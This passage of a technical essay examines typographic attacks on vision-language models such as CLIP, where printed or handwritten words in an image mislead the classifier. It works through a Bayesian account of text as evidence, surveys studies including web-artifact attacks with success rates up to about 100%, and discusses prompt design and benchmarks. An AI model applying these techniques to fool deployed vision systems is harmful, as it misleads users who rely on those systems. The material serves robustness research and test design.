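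In some of the failures that Bai and colleagues report, true text about something else in the picture misled the classifier. In a photograph of a dry cleaner, the reading program missed the word "laundromat" but found "cigarettes", "cold" and "drinks", and the model chose tobacco shop. In another, the program missed "root beer" on one can and read "ginger" and "ale", so the model answered ginger ale.

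Random reading errors did less harm than missed words. In *Words Matter*, a classifier that used only text scored 76.1 when people had marked every word by hand. Karaoglu and colleagues then added so many automatic guesses that only 6.2% of the marked areas matched a real word, and the classifier still scored 75.7. Spurious words unrelated to the class tend to average out over a large set of pictures.

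These scores are dated. Researchers still use the same pictures, as Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) do in *MCFNet*, but current vision-language models read text without a separate program, and products have become a more common test. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (Maminta and Atienza, 2026) is the closest thing to a large survey of contrastive models. The researchers tested how well 190 of them matched photographs to descriptions of 409 grocery products. The best model ranked the right product first 77.0% of the time and in its top five 94.5% of the time, while a version of OpenAI's CLIP ranked it first 56.8% of the time. Maminta and Atienza conclude that the models find the right category but struggle to rank products that look alike. Small print often distinguishes such products, so poor reading may be partly responsible, but the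 study didn't test the effect of text separately.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind and low-vision people. An answer counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. On clear photographs, GPT-4.1 was correct 98.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 95.7%. When photographs were blurred, badly framed or rotated, the figures fell to 74.9% and 71.7%. Blur often left large brand names legible but made the smaller print that gives the flavour or variety unreadable. A product's appearance can sometimes make up for missing text. One photograph cut off part of the packaging of Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, leaving only "Tid" and "DS", and both GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave the full name.

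Robots need the same skill to fetch things. *STARE* (Tokura, Korekata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches photographs of a robot's surroundings for the object in an instruction, such as the toothpaste on the same shelf as a certain brand of witch hazel. In trials with a real robot, it succeeded 80% of the time. The system scores each photograph by adding two numbers, one for how well the photograph matches the instruction overall and one for names in the instruction that also appear as text in the photograph. A weight learned in training sets how much the second number counts, and if no names match, the system uses only the first.

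### Combining appearance and text

There is a standard way to work out what that weight ought to be. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two answers after seeing some evidence. With one factor for appearance and one for text, it reads

$$\frac{P(A\mid v,w)}{P(B\mid v,w)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(v\mid A)}{P(v\mid B)}\times\frac{P(w\mid A,v)}{P(w\mid B,v)}$$

- A and B are rival answers, such as "vodka" and "water".
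- v is how the object looks apart from any text, and w is the text.
- P(A)/P(B) is the odds before anyone looks at the picture, which depends on how common the two things are in that setting.
- The last two fractions are the likelihood ratios for appearance and for text.

On a logarithmic scale, the factors in Bayes' rule add instead of multiplying, so the rule resembles Tokura and colleagues' sum of two scores. But Bayes' rule gives each word its own weight. In deciding between a hotel and a school, the word "hotel" should count for a lot and "open" for almost nothing.

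The text factor contains v as well as w because it compares how likely the words are on vodka and on water *given that the object looks like this one*. If looks and wording are independent among vodka bottles, and also among water bottles, v makes no difference. The factor then simplifies to P(w | A)/P(w | B), which anyone can estimate by counting how often the words appear on each kind of bottle.

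The text on an object and the object's appearance are often related. A brand's name and its bottle design come from the same company, so once a model has recognised the design, the name adds little evidence, and counting both in full counts the brand twice. A network that has learned the look of a logo may make this mistake even without a separate component for reading text, because its appearance factor already includes the lettering. Several words on one object raise the same problem. If "vodka" is on the front of a bottle, finding it again on the back adds little evidence. Goh and colleagues printed eight copies of a word over each picture. Together, the copies are little more evidence about the object than one would be, and a model that treated them as eight separate findings would be badly misled.

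The results in *Con-Text* fit this, though weakly. Multiplying the text score by the appearance score, which is roughly what one would do if the two were independent, gave a mean average precision of 65.0. Training one classifier on both kinds of features gave 71.0, which Karaoglu and colleagues credit to the classifier learning how text and appearance go together. But adding the scores gave 70.0, so most of the shortfall may have come from the multiplication. The scores were not true probabilities, and multiplying by a meaningless text score can ruin a good appearance score when a picture has no text.

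### An invented example: vodka or water

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the word "vodka" is visible to the camera on 80% of vodka bottles and on 1% of water bottles, perhaps because of an advertisement or a joke. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.01, or 80. Both liquids are clear, and suppose that the shape of the bottle favours neither. If vodka and water are equally common, seeing the word makes the odds 80 to 1 that the bottle holds vodka, a probability of 98.8%. In a shop that stocks twenty bottles of water for every bottle of vodka, the odds are only 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

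A missing word is also evidence. The word "vodka" can't be seen on 20% of vodka bottles and 99% of water bottles, so a bottle without it is about five times likelier to be water than vodka, if the two are equally common. The missing word isn't evidence if the photograph shows only the back of the bottle, because the word wouldn't be visible on either kind.

Now suppose that some of the labels are false. Let a be the share of vodka bottles that would show the word if every label were true, b the corresponding share of water bottles, and q the share of bottles of each kind whose labels someone has swapped for the other kind's. The likelihood ratio becomes

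$$R(q)=\frac{(1-q)\,a+q\,b}{(1-q)\,b+q\,a}$$

With a at 0.80 and b at 0.01, this gives the following values.

| Labels swapped | Likelihood ratio for "vodka" | Probability of vodka, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 44 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 8.1 | 89.0% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 11.0% |

Even a few false labels greatly weaken the evidence. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the evidence loses almost half its force, and if one in ten is wrong, it loses nine tenths. If half are wrong, the word "vodka" appears equally often on bottles of vodka and bottles of water, so it carries no information. If more than half are wrong, the word becomes evidence that the bottle contains water.

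If a fraction q of the labels is swapped, and q is less than half, the likelihood ratio can't exceed (1 − q)/q, however distinctive the word is. With 10% of labels swapped, the limit is 9. A word can outweigh odds of a million to one only if fewer than about one label in a million is swapped. Few settings are likely to be that reliable, since people refill bottles and reuse jars.

Whether a label is false depends on the question. If someone fills an empty vodka bottle with water, the label is false about the contents, but the object is still a vodka bottle. In a kitchen full of refilled bottles, a classifier should therefore give the label less weight only when the question is about the contents.

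The design of a test set also determines how reliable its text is as evidence of what an object is, often unintentionally. In the two-caption test by Westerhoff and colleagues, every note names something other than the object, so someone who knew this could get every answer right by reading the note and picking the other caption, without looking at the object. A score on such a test shows how a model behaves when every label is false, which is seldom the case in actual use.

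### The apple again

The same rule applies to the apple, again with invented numbers. Suppose the fruit's green skin, stalk and round shape favour an apple over an iPod by a million to one, which is probably an underestimate. Give the word "iPod" the same likelihood ratio that "vodka" had, 80 to one in favour of the iPod, and assume that apples and iPods are equally common beforehand. The final odds are 1,000,000 to 80, or 12,500 to one, in favour of the apple. The note is evidence for the wrong answer, so it should make us a little less sure that the object is an apple, but it is far too weak to change our conclusion.

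Even a ratio of 80 may be too high. The word "iPod" is rare on iPods, but it could still be strong evidence of one if it is rarer on other objects. Here, though, the evidence is a handwritten note with the word on it, and people rarely stick those on iPods because they have little reason to. Someone who sticks one on an apple is usually making a joke or testing a classifier. Once the kind of lettering counts as part of the evidence, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1 or even favour the apple.

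In the test described earlier, CLIP favored "Granny Smith" over "iPod" by about 800 to one before the note was added, and "iPod" over "Granny Smith" by about 40 to one afterwards. The note therefore shifted the odds by a factor of roughly 30,000. This factor is a likelihood ratio only if we treat CLIP's percentages as beliefs about the object. On that reading, CLIP gave the note hundreds of times more weight than a factor of 80, and gave the fruit's appearance far less weight than a million to one. If the note had shifted CLIP's starting odds of 800 to one by a factor of only 80, the apple would still have led by 10 to one.

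Text can therefore be real evidence and still get too much weight, even when nobody is trying to mislead the model. Garg and colleagues report that Molmo, a vision-language model, called a carton of O Organics almond milk "Horizon Organic". They attribute the mistake to the model reading "organics", even though the carton's design is completely different. The word was accurate, and it was some evidence for Horizon Organic, which uses a similar word. But so do many other brands, so the word's likelihood ratio was low and the model should have relied on the design. Garg and colleagues also suspect that models in general focus too heavily on text when there is a lot of it. Molmo's accuracy was 73.3% on clear photographs that showed a large panel of text on a flat surface, against 87.4% on clear photographs with neither a text panel nor a rounded label. However, there were only 30 such panels,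 and GPT-4.1 got 29 of them right.

A model may also respond to lettering that carries no evidence. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) asked current vision-language models to choose products from pictures of shelves to which the researchers had added letter tags. In some pictures they painted the products grey, so that nothing distinguished one from another. Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% for an even choice. This may be a different weakness from the one behind the iPod answer, because language models also favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions without pictures. In both cases, though, a tag that the researchers assign without regard to the product has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should carry no weight.

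### When someone chooses the text to mislead

So far the false labels have come from accidents that befall both kinds of bottle equally. An adversary, meaning someone who wants the model to give a wrong answer, chooses the words with the object in mind. Suppose that an adversary writes "vodka" on some of the water bottles and leaves the real vodka alone. If r is the share of water bottles that the adversary reaches, the likelihood ratio for "vodka" is

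$$R(r)=\frac{0.80}{(1-r)\times 0.01+r}$$

When r is 1%, the ratio is about 40, and when r is 10%, it is 7.3. So far this is much like the effect of random swaps. But the adversary chooses r, unlike the rate at which a factory misprints labels, and can set it to 100% for the one bottle in front of the camera. The ratio is then 0.8, which makes the word slightly better evidence of water than of vodka, because it appears on all the water bottles but only 80% of the vodka bottles. If the adversary wrote "vodka" on just enough water bottles for 80% of them to show the word, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the word would be no evidence either way.

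This removes the value of the text for a reader who knows what is going on. A reader who doesn't know will keep using the ratio of 80 from ordinary shops, and will be 98.8% confident that a bottle of water is vodka. The attack works because the reader is used to accurate labels, and the more accurate they have been, the more confident the mistake. A model trained on captioned web pictures is in much the same position, because a visible word in those pictures is usually a good guide to the caption.

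The adversary can also choose which objects to mislabel. If the model weighs text properly, a false word has little effect when the visual evidence favors the right answer by a million to one, but it can easily decide the case when two things look alike. Reading helps most in those same cases, such as identifying dry cleaners and clear drinks. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs won't reveal this danger, because nobody has chosen the words in them to exploit the model's uncertainty.

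A classifier can be suspicious of text without ignoring it everywhere. The weight it gives the words should depend on who could have put them there. Almost anyone can stick a note on an apple, but replacing a shop sign or the lettering moulded into a glass bottle takes more effort. A careful reader would therefore assign a higher likelihood ratio to "vodka" in moulded glass than to "vodka" on a scrap of paper. Appearance needs the same scrutiny, since an adversary can control that too. If someone pours water into a real vodka bottle and reseals it, both the label and the bottle's appearance favour the wrong answer, and the only way to find out is to open it.

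## Writing the prompt and the list of allowed answers

Even a model that weighed fruit and lettering correctly could give a bad answer if all its options were bad. If the only candidate captions for the apple with the note on it are "an apple" and "an iPod", CLIP has to divide all its probability between them, even though each describes only part of the picture.

### How a short list produces a confident error

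Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.26 to "an apple" and 0.30 to "an iPod" (these numbers are invented). CLIP's scale of 100 turns them into 26 and 30. After the softmax, "an iPod" is e³⁰/e²⁶ = e⁴, or about 54.6, times as probable as "an apple", so its share is 54.6/55.6, or 98%.

If we add "an apple with a note reading iPod" to the list and it scores 0.33, its scaled score is 7 above that of "an apple", and e⁷ is about 1,097.

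| Candidate caption | Invented similarity | Share with two captions | Share with three captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 0.26 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| an iPod | 0.30 | 98.2% | 4.7% |
| an apple with a note reading iPod | 0.33 | not offered | 95.2% |

"An iPod" is still 54.6 times as probable as "an apple", but its share collapsed because a better description joined the list.

Adding the new caption helps only if it scores higher than "an iPod". At 0.30 the two would tie, and at 0.28 the new caption would get a probability of about 12%.

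Softmax also divides 100% among the captions when more than one could be true of the same image. The blog AI Weirdness erased all the sheep from a photograph of Scotland and gave the result to CLIP, which assigned 89% to mountains, 6% to sheep, 4% to grass and 1% to forest. Mountains and grass can appear in one photograph, but a larger share for one caption leaves less for the others.

The longer caption for the apple relies on philosophers' distinction between using a word to name a thing ("an iPod") and mentioning the word itself ("a note reading iPod"). After seeing the trials that Gwern Branwen had pointed to, Rohin Shah drafted a summary for the Alignment Newsletter saying that the better results with longer captions showed that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

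The model may understand that the label is on the apple, but a higher score for the longer caption doesn't show this. That caption contains both "apple" and "iPod", and the picture contains something that matches each word, so those matches alone could explain the higher score.

### The swapped caption

A toy model makes the worry precise. Suppose that the encoders merely add up the concepts they detect, and that a written "iPod" counts as the same concept as a real one. Let **a** and **w** be vectors of length one, at right angles, for "apple" and "iPod". The picture's vector is **a** + λ**w**, where λ says how heavily the lettering counts relative to the fruit. The cosine similarities are then

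$$s_{\text{apple}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\qquad s_{\text{iPod}}=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\qquad s_{\text{both}}=\frac{1+\lambda}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

If λ is 1.5, "an apple" scores 0.55, "an iPod" 0.83 and the caption with both words 0.98. The longer caption scores higher than "an iPod" whenever λ is below 1 + √2, or about 2.4. So a model that can't distinguish the object from the writing would still appear to solve the typographic attack once the longer caption was available.

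The control is the swapped caption, "an iPod with a note reading apple". In the toy model it scores the same 0.98, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A model that represents the scene properly should score it clearly lower.

If we add the swapped caption to the invented similarities at 0.33, the two long captions get 48.8% each. Adding up the shares of the captions that agree on what the object is gives "apple" just under 49% and "iPod" just over 51%, so the wrong answer is ahead again. Leaving the swapped caption off the list only hides this problem.

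A photograph of the reverse scene, an iPod with a note reading "apple", is also useful. A model might score one caption higher whatever the picture shows, perhaps because its wording is more common on the web. The model passes only if it scores the right caption higher on both photographs.

CLIP is likely to have trouble with prompts that depend on which word describes which object. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh tested this again in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), using computer-generated scenes with two objects. For one such scene, CLIP had to choose between "an orange square and a blue triangle", which was correct, and "a blue square and an orange triangle". It chose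 correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of scenes, and guessing would score 50% on each. *Is CLIP ideal* (2025) gives an example in which "a purple sphere" scores very high on a picture of a purple cube and a yellow sphere.

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text vectors both contain information about which colour goes with which object. They trained linear probes to identify the colour of a named object in a scene. On the first set of scenes, the probes got 96% right from the image vectors and 100% from the text vectors, where guessing would score about 12%. Comparing the probes with guessing makes the image result look stronger than it is, because probes on an image encoder that the researchers had trained to ignore which colour went with which object still got 66%. The information is lost when CLIP compares the two vectors, because the image encoder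 and the text encoder record it in different ways.

A fairly small correction recovers much of it. The researchers multiplied every text vector by a single matrix, trained using swapped captions as wrong answers, and didn't change CLIP itself. Accuracy on new scenes rose to between 94% and 97%. The gain was smaller on real photographs. On the part of the SugarCrepe test that swaps words between two places in a caption, CLIP scored 62% and the corrected version 74%. The correction also made the model slightly worse at naming single objects, which matters for a classifier.

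So Shah's claim may be true of CLIP's image vector and false of its answers. The vector could record that the fruit is the object and "iPod" is the writing, while the comparison with captions makes little use of that information. The tests above concern colours, shapes and ordinary photographs, and telling a written word from the thing it names may be easier or harder than telling one colour from another. Goh and colleagues found units that respond both to things and to their written names, which suggests that it could be harder. Anyone who relies on combined captions should also test the swapped captions.

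Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, came close to doing so. They printed the name of a random wrong class on each of 500 ImageNet pictures and tried two lists of captions. For a cat with "dog" printed on it, the short list would contain "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". The long list would add, roughly, "an image of a cat with the word dog written on top of it" and "an image of a dog with the word dog written on top of it". With the long list, performance improved by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one.

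This is a better test than adding one long caption because both new captions mention the printed word, so mentioning it can't by itself explain the gain. But the correct caption contains both "cat" and "dog", while its rival contains only "dog", so word overlap still favours the right answer. The test lacks the option "an image of a dog with the word cat written on top of it". Without it, the experiment shows that richer captions help CLIP find the object, but not whether CLIP can tell the object from the writing.

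### Describing text that nobody expected

Cheng and colleagues could write the printed word into the captions because they had chosen it, but someone running a classifier doesn't know what text the next photograph will contain.

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of this problem in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They searched Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web pictures, for text and graphics that someone might paste into an image to change a model's answer, and found about 87,000 candidates. They sorted these into plain text, graphics with text and graphics without it. They excluded text that spelled out a class name, so the words that worked were near misses such as "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". Brown logos made models more likely to answer "brown hair" for faces, and red-and-white designs made them more likely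 to answer "Japan" for photographs.

These additions covered a small part of the picture but still changed the answers of CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA, with success rates of up to 90%. Combining text with graphics brought some rates close to 100%. The researchers counted only pictures that the model classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same area, to make sure the additions hadn't merely hidden something important.

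Qraitem and colleagues' defence is to add a description of any text or graphics in the image to the prompt. One program reads the text, another finds logos and symbols, and a captioning model describes them, as in "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". Their conference slides include the example "An image of an adult person with the word 'Senton' on the top left." LLaVA needs no separate programs because it can describe the text and graphics itself when prompted.

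The prompts reduced success rates by up to 15% compared with standard ones. Text remained the most effective kind of addition even with the new prompts. The prompts helped least against graphics without text, possibly because a prompt can repeat a word exactly but can only approximate a logo. A description such as "a brown circular logo" may leave out the feature that changed the answer.

Adding the same phrase about the lettering to every caption can help even though it favours no class. Every caption then describes the lettering, so differences in how well the captions match the image depend more on the object. But a contrastive model doesn't have to use the phrase this way. If it treats captions as bags of words, it may associate "a young person with the word senior written on the picture" with an old person because the caption contains "senior".

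### Telling the encoder what to represent

Cheng and colleagues also made heatmaps of which parts of a picture contributed most to its match with each caption. The heatmaps highlighted the cat's face for captions about "an image of" a cat, and the lettering for captions about a "word". They concluded that the caption guides the attention of CLIP's image encoder, but this can't be literally true because the encoder never receives the caption. The heatmaps only show which pixels support each match.

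*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) introduces LIVE, an encoder for which the claim is true. LIVE starts from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. An existing text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, a small added layer adapts it, and the image encoder processes the result together with the picture. The same photograph therefore gives different vectors for "find the fruit" and "find the text".

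To train the system, the Google researchers had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which gave about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. Training brought the vector for each picture and question close to the text vector of the right answer. The trained system can choose among written answers without a large language model.

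They compared this with simpler ways of giving an ordinary contrastive model a question. The table gives accuracy for the largest version of SigLIP 2 they used. GQA is an existing test of questions about pictures. Gemini wrote the questions and answers for both the last column and the training data, so LIVE has an advantage in that column.

| Where the question goes | GQA | Gemini's questions about ImageNet pictures |
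|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.4% | 38.0% |
| Added to the finished picture vector | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Written into every candidate answer | 17.8% | 60.9% |
| Into the image encoder (LIVE) | 68.2% | 87.1% |

Anyone with an ordinary contrastive model can use the method in the third row, which spells out the question in the candidate answers. It helped a lot on one test and hardly at all on the other. LIVE had extra training that the other systems lacked, but the training alone doesn't explain its lead. A smaller version of LIVE fell from 67.4% to 13.1% on GQA when it was given "Caption the image" instead of the specific questions.

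Mao and colleagues also tried LIVE on an apple labelled "iPod". The encoder focused on the label when prompted about the text and on the apple when prompted about the fruit. In a larger test, they printed the name of one ImageNet class on a picture of another and asked for either the word or the object.

| Task | SigLIP 2 without instructions | LIVE with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Name the printed word | 10.5% | 39.0% |
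| Name the object despite the printed word | 48.3% | 51.5% |

Reading improves a lot, though LIVE still misses the word in most pictures. Naming the object improves by only about three points, much less than the heatmaps of the apple would suggest. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. The instruction for naming the object was "Ignoring text, what is the object?", which is close to a negation, and Mao and colleagues say that their text encoder may handle negation poorly.

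LIVE's flexibility also makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. With no instruction, a closely related version classified only 49.3% of ImageNet images correctly. The researchers had Gemini try different wordings, and "Classify the main object" raised the figure to 68.2%. They have no principled way to find the best wording, so a user would have to search again for each new task.

### Asking a vision-language model to describe first

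A vision-language model can take an instruction without a special encoder, but test designers often also give it a short list of answers. Cheng and colleagues at first told their models to reply with only an option's letter.

In one study, researchers put misleading words on 1,570 pictures and asked about objects, colours, quantities and common sense. Each word matched the type of question, so a picture used for a colour question had the name of a wrong colour on it. They then gave LLaVA-1.5 increasingly demanding prompts.

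| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Accuracy with a misleading word | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter of the answer | 87.3% | 45.2% | 42 |
| Attention to visual features, then the letter | 88.6% | 57.0% | 32 |
| A description, then an answer | 93.4% | 69.3% | 24 |
| Attention to visual features and a detailed description, then an answer | 92.8% | 73.1% | 20 |
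| The same, followed by a second, closer description | 92.3% | 74.0% | 18 |

Telling the model to attend to colours and shapes removed about ten points of the gap, and letting it describe the picture before answering removed about eight more. Once the model has written "a brown dog on a sofa", its language half can use those words as well as the picture. Asking it to look again helped little and made every answer slower. Between the first prompt and the last, the gap fell from 30 points to about 9 for questions about colours, but only from 34 to about 20 for questions about counting.

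Prompts that also told the model to ignore printed text narrowed the gap further, and the smallest average gap the paper reports is 13.9 points. That instruction suits a test in which every added word is false, but not a photo of a root beer bottle, where the label correctly identifies the drink.

These figures come from models that are now outdated. GPT-4o answered a plain question almost perfectly on Westerhoff and colleagues' handwritten notes, so a strong model may not need an elaborate prompt for simple cases. Prompting still had limits in 2025, when Qraitem and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe text and graphics and the attacks became less effective but kept working. Training the model to use text selectively, or learning part of the prompt from examples, goes beyond rewording the prompt and counts as a repair.

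### Choosing what to write

The prompt should name the property wanted. Asking a vision-language model "What variety of fruit is this?" takes no more effort than asking "What is this?" and removes most of the ambiguity. For a contrastive model, the list of captions specifies the property, so a fruit sorter's list should contain only varieties of fruit. In the six-caption test of the apple labelled "iPod", deleting the "iPod" caption would have restored the right answer, because "Granny Smith" came second.

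Pruning the list has two drawbacks. The sorter will now classify a real iPod as some kind of fruit, and a written word can still push the answer towards the remaining caption closest to it. When Noever and Miller Noever wrote "beetle" on an apple and the list had no such entry, CLIP chose "bee". A note reading "lemon" would be a much more serious problem for a fruit sorter than one reading "iPod".

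**Adding combined captions** to the list suits a contrastive model when the same few words keep appearing, as on price stickers in a shop. Whoever writes the list has to foresee the text, and the number of captions grows quickly. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, covering every class name on every object of another class would take 999,000 extra captions, not counting misspellings. A text reader reduces this to 1,000 per picture, but the system must then encode new captions each time instead of storing them in advance, and the captions will leave out any word the reader misses. The list should also include the swapped captions, even though they may lower the score, because a system that can't reject them hasn't established what the object is.

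**The prompt can ask for two fields, one for the object and one for the text.** This works best with vision-language models, which can copy out words that aren't on any list. For a blind person choosing a drink, the prompt could ask what the bottle appears to hold, what the label says word for word, and whether the two conflict. The answer takes longer to hear, and if it goes to a program instead of a person, someone has to write a rule for conflicts. A contrastive model needs two lists, one of objects and one of words, but it compares both with the same picture vector, so the lettering can still corrupt the object field. An encoder like LIVE can make a separate vector for each field, but it has to process every picture twice.

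**Allow "uncertain".** A vision-language model can give this answer if the prompt permits it. For CLIP it is harder. A caption reading "something else" is just one more piece of text, and few photographs on the web have captions like it, so it may hardly ever win. Rejecting answers below some percentage doesn't solve the problem either, because CLIP's answer of "iPod" for the apple would have passed most thresholds. SigLIP offers a better starting point, because it scores each caption separately:

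$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,s_k+b)}}$$

Here s_k is the similarity between the picture and caption k, and t and b are numbers learned in training. These probabilities needn't add up to one. "An apple" and "the word iPod" can both score high, and if every caption scores low, the system can decline to answer. The deployer still has to choose the cut-off, using pictures like those the system will be used on. A strict cut-off withholds some correct answers, while a loose one lets confident mistakes through. A misleading note can make a wrong caption score high under this formula too.

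## Testing whether a model reads at the right times

A prompt can ask for the object or for the text, but only a test shows whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Most published tests add a false word to a picture and ask only what the object is. They count how often the model still names the object, so a model that can't read at all would do very well.

### What a test with only false labels leaves out

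Flipping pictures left to right is an easy way to stop a model from reading, because it makes writing mostly unreadable while leaving objects such as dogs recognizable. In *CLIP in Mirror* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues compared CLIP's results on normal and mirrored pictures. The last row of the table covers only photographs of real objects with wrong tags on them.

| CLIP's task | Normal pictures | Mirrored pictures |
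|---|---|---|
| Name the object, no word added | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Name the object, false word added | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| Read the false word | 36.4% | 0.6% |

A test that reports only the middle row would count mirroring as a gain of 18 points, even though mirroring would ruin a system that has to read shop signs.

The same bias can distort comparisons between unaltered models. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on 1,000 photographs of wrongly tagged objects. One version named 46.7% of the objects and read 40.3% of the tags. The other, which has a different kind of image encoder, named 31.8% of the objects and read 66.4% of the tags. The first version looks clearly better on object questions alone, but part of its lead may come from reading tags less well.

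A model can also pass such a test by reading the answer written in the picture and avoiding it, as it could with the notes of Westerhoff and colleagues. This strategy would usually fail in a shop, where most labels are true.

### Two questions and three kinds of text

A fuller test includes an object question and a reading question about the same scene, each tried with no added text, with false text and with true text. For the apple, the note would be blank, read "iPod" or read "apple". The table shows how four invented models would do. One names the object whatever the question is. Another repeats any text it finds and otherwise names the object. A third names the object but never answers with a word written in the picture. The last names the object or reads the text, depending on the question.

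| Question | Note | Always names the object | Repeats any text | Avoids written words | Follows the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | blank | right | right | right | right |
| What is the object? | "iPod" | right | wrong | right | right |
| What is the object? | "apple" | right | right | wrong | right |
| What does the note say? | blank | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
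| What does the note say? | "iPod" | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| What does the note say? | "apple" | right | right | wrong | right |

The usual test uses the second row, often with the first for comparison. It detects only the model that repeats any text. True labels alone can't test whether a model reads, because a model that looks only at the fruit also answers "apple", as the last row shows.

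Two differences summarise the object questions. Writing A for accuracy,

$$\text{harm}=A_{\text{none}}-A_{\text{false}},\qquad \text{benefit}=A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{none}}$$

A model that can't read has a harm and a benefit of zero. A model that avoids written words has a negative benefit. A model that reads at the right times should show a large benefit on objects that look alike and almost no harm on objects that look distinctive. It will also show some harm on the lookalikes, as with the water bottle labelled "vodka". The false-label condition is therefore a fair test of object recognition only when appearance alone is enough to identify the object, which the tester should check using the pictures without added text.

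Asking both questions about the same picture also makes it possible to check whether the question has any effect. When the label is false, no single answer is right for both the object and the text. If O is the share of object questions answered correctly and R the share of reading questions, then the share of pictures on which the model gets both right is at least

$$O+R-1$$

If O and R add up to 100% or less, the model could be giving the same answer to both questions every time. For the two versions of CLIP on the wrongly tagged objects, the totals are 87.0% and 98.2%, so these scores are not evidence that CLIP responded to the difference between "a photo of" and "text of" in the candidate captions. CLIP may still have responded to it, since a model can follow the question and make many mistakes.

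The scene should stay the same when the question changes. Reading tests tend to use pages and signs, while object tests use photographs of objects, so a model could score well on both by reading text in the first kind of picture and ignoring it in the second, regardless of the question.

Psychologists have long run a similar experiment on people, printing a word over a picture and timing how fast participants name the picture. According to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), people are fastest when the word is the picture's name. They are slower when the overlay is a meaningless string such as "XXXXX", slower again with an unrelated word, and slowest with a wrong word from the same category. The meaningless string is worth including in tests of models because it covers about as much of the picture as a word does, so any extra loss of accuracy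 with the word must come from what it spells.

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, adapted this experiment to models with an image encoder and a text encoder. They varied how general the word and the question were. Their design suggests that classifying text as true or false isn't always enough. The word "animal" on a picture of a dog is true, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know which animal it is.

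### A small crossed test with coloured words

In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment from 1935, people see colour words printed in various inks and name the ink colour. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave the task to CLIP. They made 100 pictures by printing ten colour words in each of ten colours, and had CLIP choose among captions about the word ("The text says red") or about the ink ("The text is written in red color").

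| What the captions describe | Word and ink match (10 pictures) | Word and ink differ (90 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| The word | 100% | 97.8% |
| The ink | 100% | 20.0% |

On the matching pictures, CLIP appears to do both tasks perfectly. On the others, it did very well when asked about the word and very badly when asked about the ink, so testing only one task would be misleading. The average of the two scores, 59%, doesn't show this gap. Since the scores add up to 117.8%, CLIP must have got both answers right on at least 17.8% of these pictures, so the captions did make some difference. The gap was larger for SigLIP-2, which scored 100% for the word and 5 to 6% for the ink.

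When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonwords, CLIP named the ink colour correctly about 78% of the time. So CLIP can detect the ink colour, but a meaningful colour word interferes with naming it. Ink colour is a much weaker visual cue than an apple, though, and we can't infer from the 20% figure how often CLIP would get a labelled fruit wrong.

The study also shows how much accuracy depends on the wording of the question. Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, named the ink color on 60.0% of the conflicting pictures when the researchers just asked for it, but on 31.1% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the written word. Accuracy with other wordings ranged from 24% to 97%. A low score on a test with one prompt may therefore reflect the wording more than the model.

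### How RIO-Bench crosses the two questions

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, December 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, the largest test of this kind on ordinary photographs. For both kinds of question, it includes two of the three text conditions, no text and false text.

The photographs come from TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a scene. TextVQA took them from Open Images, the collection in which Takeshita and colleagues counted words on objects, so each photograph already had both a reading question and a list of objects. Waseda and colleagues kept one question per photograph, which left 3,166 photographs for validation and 21,953 for training.

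They then wrote the object questions. A photograph may have both "animal" and "cat" as labels for the same thing, so they dropped any label that was a more general term for another. They preferred the more specific of the remaining labels and used CLIP to choose the one that best matched the picture. This label became the right answer to "Which object is present in the image?" The three wrong options came from the Open Images class hierarchy. The hard one shares a parent class with the right answer, the medium one shares a grandparent, and the easy one is more distantly related. An open-ended version asks what objects can be seen.

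To make an attacked picture for the object question, a program printed one of those three wrong options on the photograph. It randomly chose a position, one of eight bright colours and a letter height of 24 to 32 pixels, and avoided covering existing text.

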